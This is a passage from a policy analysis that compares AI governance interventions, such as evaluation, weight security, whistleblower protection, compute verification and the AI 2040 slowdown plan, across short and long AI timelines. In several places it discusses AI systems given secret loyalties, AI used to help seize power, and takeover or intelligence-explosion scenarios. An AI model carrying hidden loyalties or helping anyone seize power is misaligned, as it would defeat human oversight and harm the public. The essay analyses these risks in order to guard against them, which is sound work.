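Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first kind includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These remain useful even if a completely different kind of AI replaces today's. The second kind includes strict near-term safety requirements, which suit short timelines, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which suits long ones.

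They also match each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action. Security measures should respond to AI capabilities, while support for workers should respond to visible effects on jobs and wages, although governments need years to build the systems that deliver it. Funding for research and training should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.

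This sorting is sensible, but it understates the drawbacks of preparing. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that early rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. They also acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations would come too late under the shortest credible timelines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from RAND, proposes a related strategy that avoids choosing a timeline. It aims to prevent strategic disasters whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

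### Eight interventions compared

The lead times and ratings below are rough judgements. A lead time is the time from a decision to act until the first substantial effect. The longer figures are for the most ambitious versions of an intervention.

| Intervention | Lead time | Value in lock-in scenario | Value in adjustment scenario | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation and incident reporting | 3 months to 2 years | High | High | Companies limit access or redact results |
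| Protection of model weights | Weeks to 5 years | High | Medium | An insider steals them, or the owner misuses them |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 to 2 years | High | Medium | The law covers too few people |
| International verification | 2 to 10 years | High if ready in time | Medium | Governments never agree on a deal |
| Limits on concentrated power | Weeks to 10 years | Very high | High | The people they would bind block them |
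| Worker support | 2 to 5 years | Low to medium | High | Governments start after the layoffs |
| Training new researchers | 3 months to 15 years | High if short, low if long | High | Graduates arrive late or speed up AI instead |
| Public deliberation on values | 1 to 30 years | Medium | Very high | Nobody acts on the result |

**Evaluation and incident reporting** come closest to being robust across both scenarios. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so evaluators can produce useful evidence even on a short timeline. On a long one, the same records of what went wrong can help insurers set prices and courts decide who is liable. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become a permanent feature of a world full of AI agents, in which case a country's gain from AI will depend partly on how well it limits the losses. However,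 the company being evaluated controls what evaluators may see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed. A legal right of access would help more than additional voluntary studies.

**Whistleblower protection** helps employees reveal what a company hides from evaluators. It could matter a great deal in a plot to give an AI a secret loyalty, because perhaps only a few engineers would know about it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect the following January, so legislatures can act quickly. But its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team might have to rely on general labour law. Whistleblowing also becomes less useful as a company replaces its staff with AI, because fewer people remain who could notice misconduct.

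**Protecting model weights** stops a thief from getting a finished system without paying to train it. A company needs only weeks to restrict who can copy the weights, but years to build data centres that could withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. The benefit is greatest if a small lead is decisive. If takeoff is slow, a stolen model soon goes out of date and the loss is mostly commercial. Good security does not stop the owner from misusing the model, and the secrecy that comes with it can make misuse harder to detect.

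For that reason, weight protection needs to be paired with **limits on concentrated power**. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in their work on coups, recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power, and that auditors search them for secret loyalties. A company could also require several people to approve any change to a model's instructions, and keep a record that outsiders can inspect. It could adopt such a rule in weeks, whereas a constitutional limit on a president's use of AI soldiers might take a decade. The people who can adopt these limits are often the ones they would restrain, so the best time to adopt them is before anyone knows who will gain power. Even without a coup, the limits would be useful in a scenario like CFG's Big AI, in which a few companies gradually become indispensable.

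**International verification** lets countries check one another's AI projects without trusting one another. Kokotajlo argued in an interview that this is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers might need a year or two to develop it, but governments could take far longer to agree on a treaty, or never sign one. Without funding now, a president who wanted a deal in 2029 would have to wait for the equipment.

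**Worker support** does little to stop a takeover or a coup. It may slow the gradual loss of people's influence, because people with an income are harder to ignore. The employment data are still mixed, so a government has reason to hesitate before spending heavily, but it can pass a law now that triggers payments when unemployment among workers exposed to AI crosses a set level. If AI displaced many kinds of office worker at once, retraining would be of limited use because there might be few new jobs to retrain for.

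**Training new researchers** works in both scenarios only if the programme is short or its participants graduate in stages. A three-month fellowship can move an experienced engineer into safety work before 2028, while a doctorate begun in 2027 depends on a longer timeline. Some graduates will end up making AI more capable, and AI may take over much of the technical work they trained for. Programmes that teach people to choose questions and judge results are more likely to stay useful, because AI has so far been worst at those parts of research.

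**Public deliberation on values** looks like the slowest of the eight interventions, but parts of it can be quick. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair, began meeting in late 2016. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion in April 2017, and voters approved the change in May 2018. But the Irish had argued about abortion for decades, while most people have barely begun to think about AI's place in society.

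A good example is the moral status of AI, meaning whether it matters, for the AI's own sake, how people treat it. If some AI systems can suffer and the law treats them all as property, companies could repeat the wrong in millions of copies and would have a large financial interest in keeping the law. Giving votes to AI systems that feel nothing would let whoever could make the most copies win elections. A short window leaves no time to settle the question, so the best use of early deliberation is to avoid answers that nobody could later correct. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which costs little and leaves the question open.

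### Where the two camps agree

Despite their strong disagreements, Kokotajlo and colleagues from the AI Futures Project found some common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor in a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should not yet let AI make important decisions or control critical systems. They endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to track the industry better. They also agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad.

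Two camps with very different starting points agree on evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which strengthens the case for these measures. The agreement is less informative about the other interventions, because the camps can both want governments to know more while disagreeing entirely about what governments should do with the knowledge.

### When the scenarios call for opposite measures

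Publishing model weights is the clearest example of an intervention that helps in one scenario but could do harm in the other. Over a long adjustment, open models let small firms, poor countries and independent researchers use AI without a large company's permission. In the lock-in scenario, one published model could give everyone a dangerous capability, and nobody could recall it. A company could partly resolve this conflict by publishing weights only after evaluators have had a year or two to see what the model can do and defenders have had time to prepare. The delay would reduce public access somewhat, and it would fail if the danger appeared only after publication.

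Central control poses a similar problem. Putting the most advanced AI in one government project might prevent a careless race, but it might also give one leader the means to stay in power.

In either scenario, an early rule may prevent a catastrophe, but a poorly designed one could last for centuries if lock-in follows. Legislators have two main ways to guard against this. An *expiry clause* ends a law on a set date unless they renew it, while a *review clause* only requires them to reconsider it.

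Sunset clauses do not always work as intended. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The American ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, although many of its supporters wanted to keep it. Expiry therefore suits some AI rules much better than others. Emergency powers, monopolies and ownership rights over AI workers should lapse unless legislators renew them. A ban on secret loyalties should be permanent, because a would-be dictator could end a temporary ban just by blocking its renewal.

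Fixed review dates can also come too late. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a full review by August 2029 and every four years after that. If TED-AI arrives in early 2028, the first full review could come more than a year later, and the next in 2033. A law could instead require a review on a fixed date or when AI reaches a stated capability, whichever comes first. Even then, a review helps only if the legislature still has the power to change the law.

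### Lengthening the window

People can lengthen the window as well as forecast it. If governments slowed AI development enough to delay TED-AI from 2028 to 2033, every slow intervention in the table would have five more years.

Mild versions of this don't need a treaty. Kokotajlo's near-term list includes a limit on research compute, which might require a company to use 80% of its chips to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. If a company now uses 60% for research, the limit would cut its research compute to a third. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, that cut slows progress to about 61% of its former pace if research labour stays constant. If AI running on the same chips does most of the research, the cut also reduces research labour, and progress falls towards a third of its former pace. The rule would therefore slow progress more as companies automated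 their research. But companies would try to pass research off as customer service, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing.

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the main steps:

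1. In the late 2020s, the two countries agree to track all AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The plan's modellers think inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips.
2. From the early 2030s, both countries set the same limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of top human experts. AI systems under heavy guard then spend years working on alignment.
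4. Around 2040, if people are confident that the problem is solved, they give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Companies would also have to publish their AI research, which would let others catch up and let the public see what values an AI has. Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and everyone else would live on a public dividend.

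The plan has a time limit because delay is also risky. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and the hidden 1.5% of chips could eventually support a secret takeoff, though the modellers think that would take more than ten years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make dangerous AI steadily easier to train in secret.

Computing power would also accumulate during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

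*AI 2040* tries to prevent this by letting each country destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because its own data centres would be destroyed in return. A country that discovered cheating would have to choose within days between wrecking much of its economy and joining the race. Forethought suggests limiting new chips first and letting software improve slowly. This is good adaptive planning because it keeps the other option open. Governments could later relax a limit on chips, but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of data centres. Forethought says the main drawback is that improving AI through better software is probably less safe than using more computing power, because the resulting systems may reason in ways that people can't read. Software advances also leak to secret projects more easily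 than hardware does.

Other critics doubt that anyone would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to China, such as time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents shout and bargain until they reach an agreement. The critique also warns that monitoring most AI use would let governments watch almost everything people do. In a reply, one of the plan's authors concedes that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but argues that the alternatives are worse on this point.

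Séb Krier, another critic, thinks the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this the opposite of the truth. The plan does allow a pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but people may come to treat the date in its title, 2040, as a deadline.

*AI 2040* is still very fast for someone who expects a long adjustment. Its handover comes 14 years from now, which is less than halfway through a 30-year adjustment and a year before the funder's last students are ready. It would extend a short window to the upper end of the lock-in scenario, but would not by itself produce the adjustment scenario.

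Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate a 5 to 20% chance that governments adopt the deal or something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt such a deal and avoid catastrophe. That is too low to rely on, but high enough to justify preparing the parts that take longest, especially since verification and transparency would be useful even without the full deal.

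### How fast governments moved in 2026

Government action in late 2026 gives some idea of which lead times are realistic. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That is three months after the signing, so governments and companies can act even when they have very little time. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and companies can quickly abandon voluntary commitments.

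On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI that would cover oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should wait until the international principles are agreed, even though the bill would be quicker to complete. Parliament could require incident reporting at home while the talks continued.

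The European Union has the strongest legal powers but took the longest to get them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. The Commission got its full enforcement powers more than five years after it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. If a law proposed today took as long, regulators would get their full powers in March 2032, about three months after the shortest window in the lock-in scenario closes.
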